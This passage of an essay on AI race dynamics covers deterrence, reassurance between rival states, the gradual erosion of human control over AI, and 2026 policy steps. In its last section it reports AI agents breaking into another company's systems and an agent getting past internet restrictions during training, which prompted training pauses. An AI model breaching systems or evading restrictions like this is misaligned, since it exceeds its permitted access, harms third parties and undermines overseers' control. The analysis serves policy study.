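A rival might also hold back from sabotage if it believed that the leader would not abuse its power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the ability to. They criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence and not considering how a state might earn that trust.

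A rival's fear depends on three chances: that AI can give a state overwhelming power, that the United States will get such an AI, and that it will then use it against the rival. Suppose the rival puts each at 70%. The combined chance is about 34%, which is above the 30% at which the government in the earlier example had reason to attack. If the United States reassures the rival enough to lower only the last estimate, from 70% to 60%, the total falls to 29% and the attack is no longer worthwhile. But if the rival is certain of the first two, the United States has to bring the last estimate below 30%.

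Patell and Guest see two obstacles to reassurance. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is a form of the commitment problem behind preventive war. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions may change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack its rivals in this way. Such guarantees might require technology that does not exist yet.

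A government would also have to speak for its companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power.

Gradual progress makes reassurance easier in some ways. Rivals remain unsure for longer whether anyone will get a decisive advantage, and the leader's promises may need to last only until rivals catch up. The leader also has many chances to show restraint while its lead is small. But a leader that intended to dominate its rivals would have good reason to behave well until its lead was large enough, so early restraint is weak evidence of how a leader will act after that point.

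### Hardening and promised retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite course, which is to harden and hide projects and promise retaliation. This would keep a decisive American victory possible. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks well-coordinated red lines and escalation ladders.

This strategy has a clearer trigger than MAIM, at least against open attacks, since a missile hitting a datacenter is unmistakable. But it leaves the rival facing a hidden project that grows behind stronger defences, and it weakens any reassurance the leader offers, because the rival cannot inspect the project to check it. Mazarr's proposal avoids part of this problem by combining protection with restraint. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article prefers the opposite approach, and suggests that states might agree to keep their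 chips concentrated and exposed even when better technology would let them spread out.

The next table applies MIRI's seven conditions to the arrangements that rely on threats. In the last column, the unwanted action is an attack on an AI project.

| Condition | Computing limits | Three-level scale | Joint recursion | Promised retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way around the line | Mostly, until algorithms improve | Yes, if states count human work honestly | Only with limits on outside projects | Yes |
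| Others can monitor it | Yes at large sites | Only from inside the laboratory | Yes inside the project | Yes for strikes, often not for covert sabotage |
| Clear to both sides | Yes | Yes, once they agree on a measure | Only if they define "slow" | Yes for strikes |
| Able to respond | Yes against known sites | Yes at the lower levels | Yes, if the off-switch works | Yes |
| Willing to respond | Doubtful for a small excess | Likely at the lower levels | More likely, if members decide together | Doubtful for minor attacks |
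| Cost exceeds the gain | Uncertain | Possible, if developers must share their gains | Depends on how members divide the benefits | Likely for strikes |
| Rival weighs consequences | Depends on its leaders | Depends on its leaders | Depends on its leaders | Depends on its leaders |

Computing limits are the easiest for outsiders to observe, while the three-level scale is the most likely to draw a response when breached. States could combine them, using computing limits to keep research in known places and the scale to regulate what happens there.

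### A danger without a target

None of these arrangements would do much about erosion of control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a firm that refuses to hand decisions to AI loses business to those that do. The work becomes too fast and complex for people to follow, so supervising it takes more AI, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control. Armies face the same pressure, because an army that gave up AI would be weaker than its enemies.

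No datacenter or laboratory causes this process, so a foreign government has no project to disable. Bringing down the AI services a whole economy relies on would resemble an attack on its power grid, and the attacker would remain just as dependent on its own AI.

The time to act can run out because stopping becomes too expensive. Suppose that switching off a country's AI would cost it 1% of its output this year, and that the cost doubles annually. A government willing to lose up to 10% could still act in three years, at a cost of 8%, but not in four, at 16%, even though the danger might be much more obvious by then. Any international off-switch has the same problem, since governments may hesitate to use one that would shut down their own hospitals and banks.

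Computing limits might not help either. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing AI, so an economy could become steadily more dependent on systems no better than today's.

The remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are mainly domestic. Besides better forecasting, they want AIs to have legal duties to take reasonable care, tell the truth and put their users' interests first. These duties are useful, but a company with a thousand loyal AIs can still be one that nobody understands. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about a recursion, where controlling each AI does not guarantee control of the whole population. They also suggest giving every citizen a key to some computing power that only that citizen could use or rent out. This would spread bargaining power, but most people would probably rent out their share because they would otherwise lose income.

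Governments could negotiate most usefully over military dependence on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, but consider it less important for minor engagements. Two rivals could adopt that rule together, so that neither feared being slower than the other. For civilian systems, governments could require essential services to practise running without AI, which would at least show how long they could manage without it.

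### What governments and companies did in 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Governments have not gone that far. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement used a different name for the talks, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

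Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditors could become the evaluators that a graduated scale needs, but China would have little reason to rely on auditors that American companies chose.

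The companies have also discussed slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. However, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that earlier in the year Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In a close race, it is hard for a company to keep to a threshold it sets for itself.

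Companies did pause some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company halted part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions during training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

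OpenAI paused in response to conspicuous incidents, whereas the rising share of automated research at Anthropic did not lead to a comparable pause. This is consistent with people responding more readily to events than to trends. It also suggests that a gradual danger might produce some usable warnings, though each company decided for itself what counted as a warning and how long to stop.

No state appears to have publicly declared automated AI research a red line. The reported terms of the White House accord and the American–Chinese dialogue do not include such a red line either, although the dialogue would give the two governments a place to discuss one.
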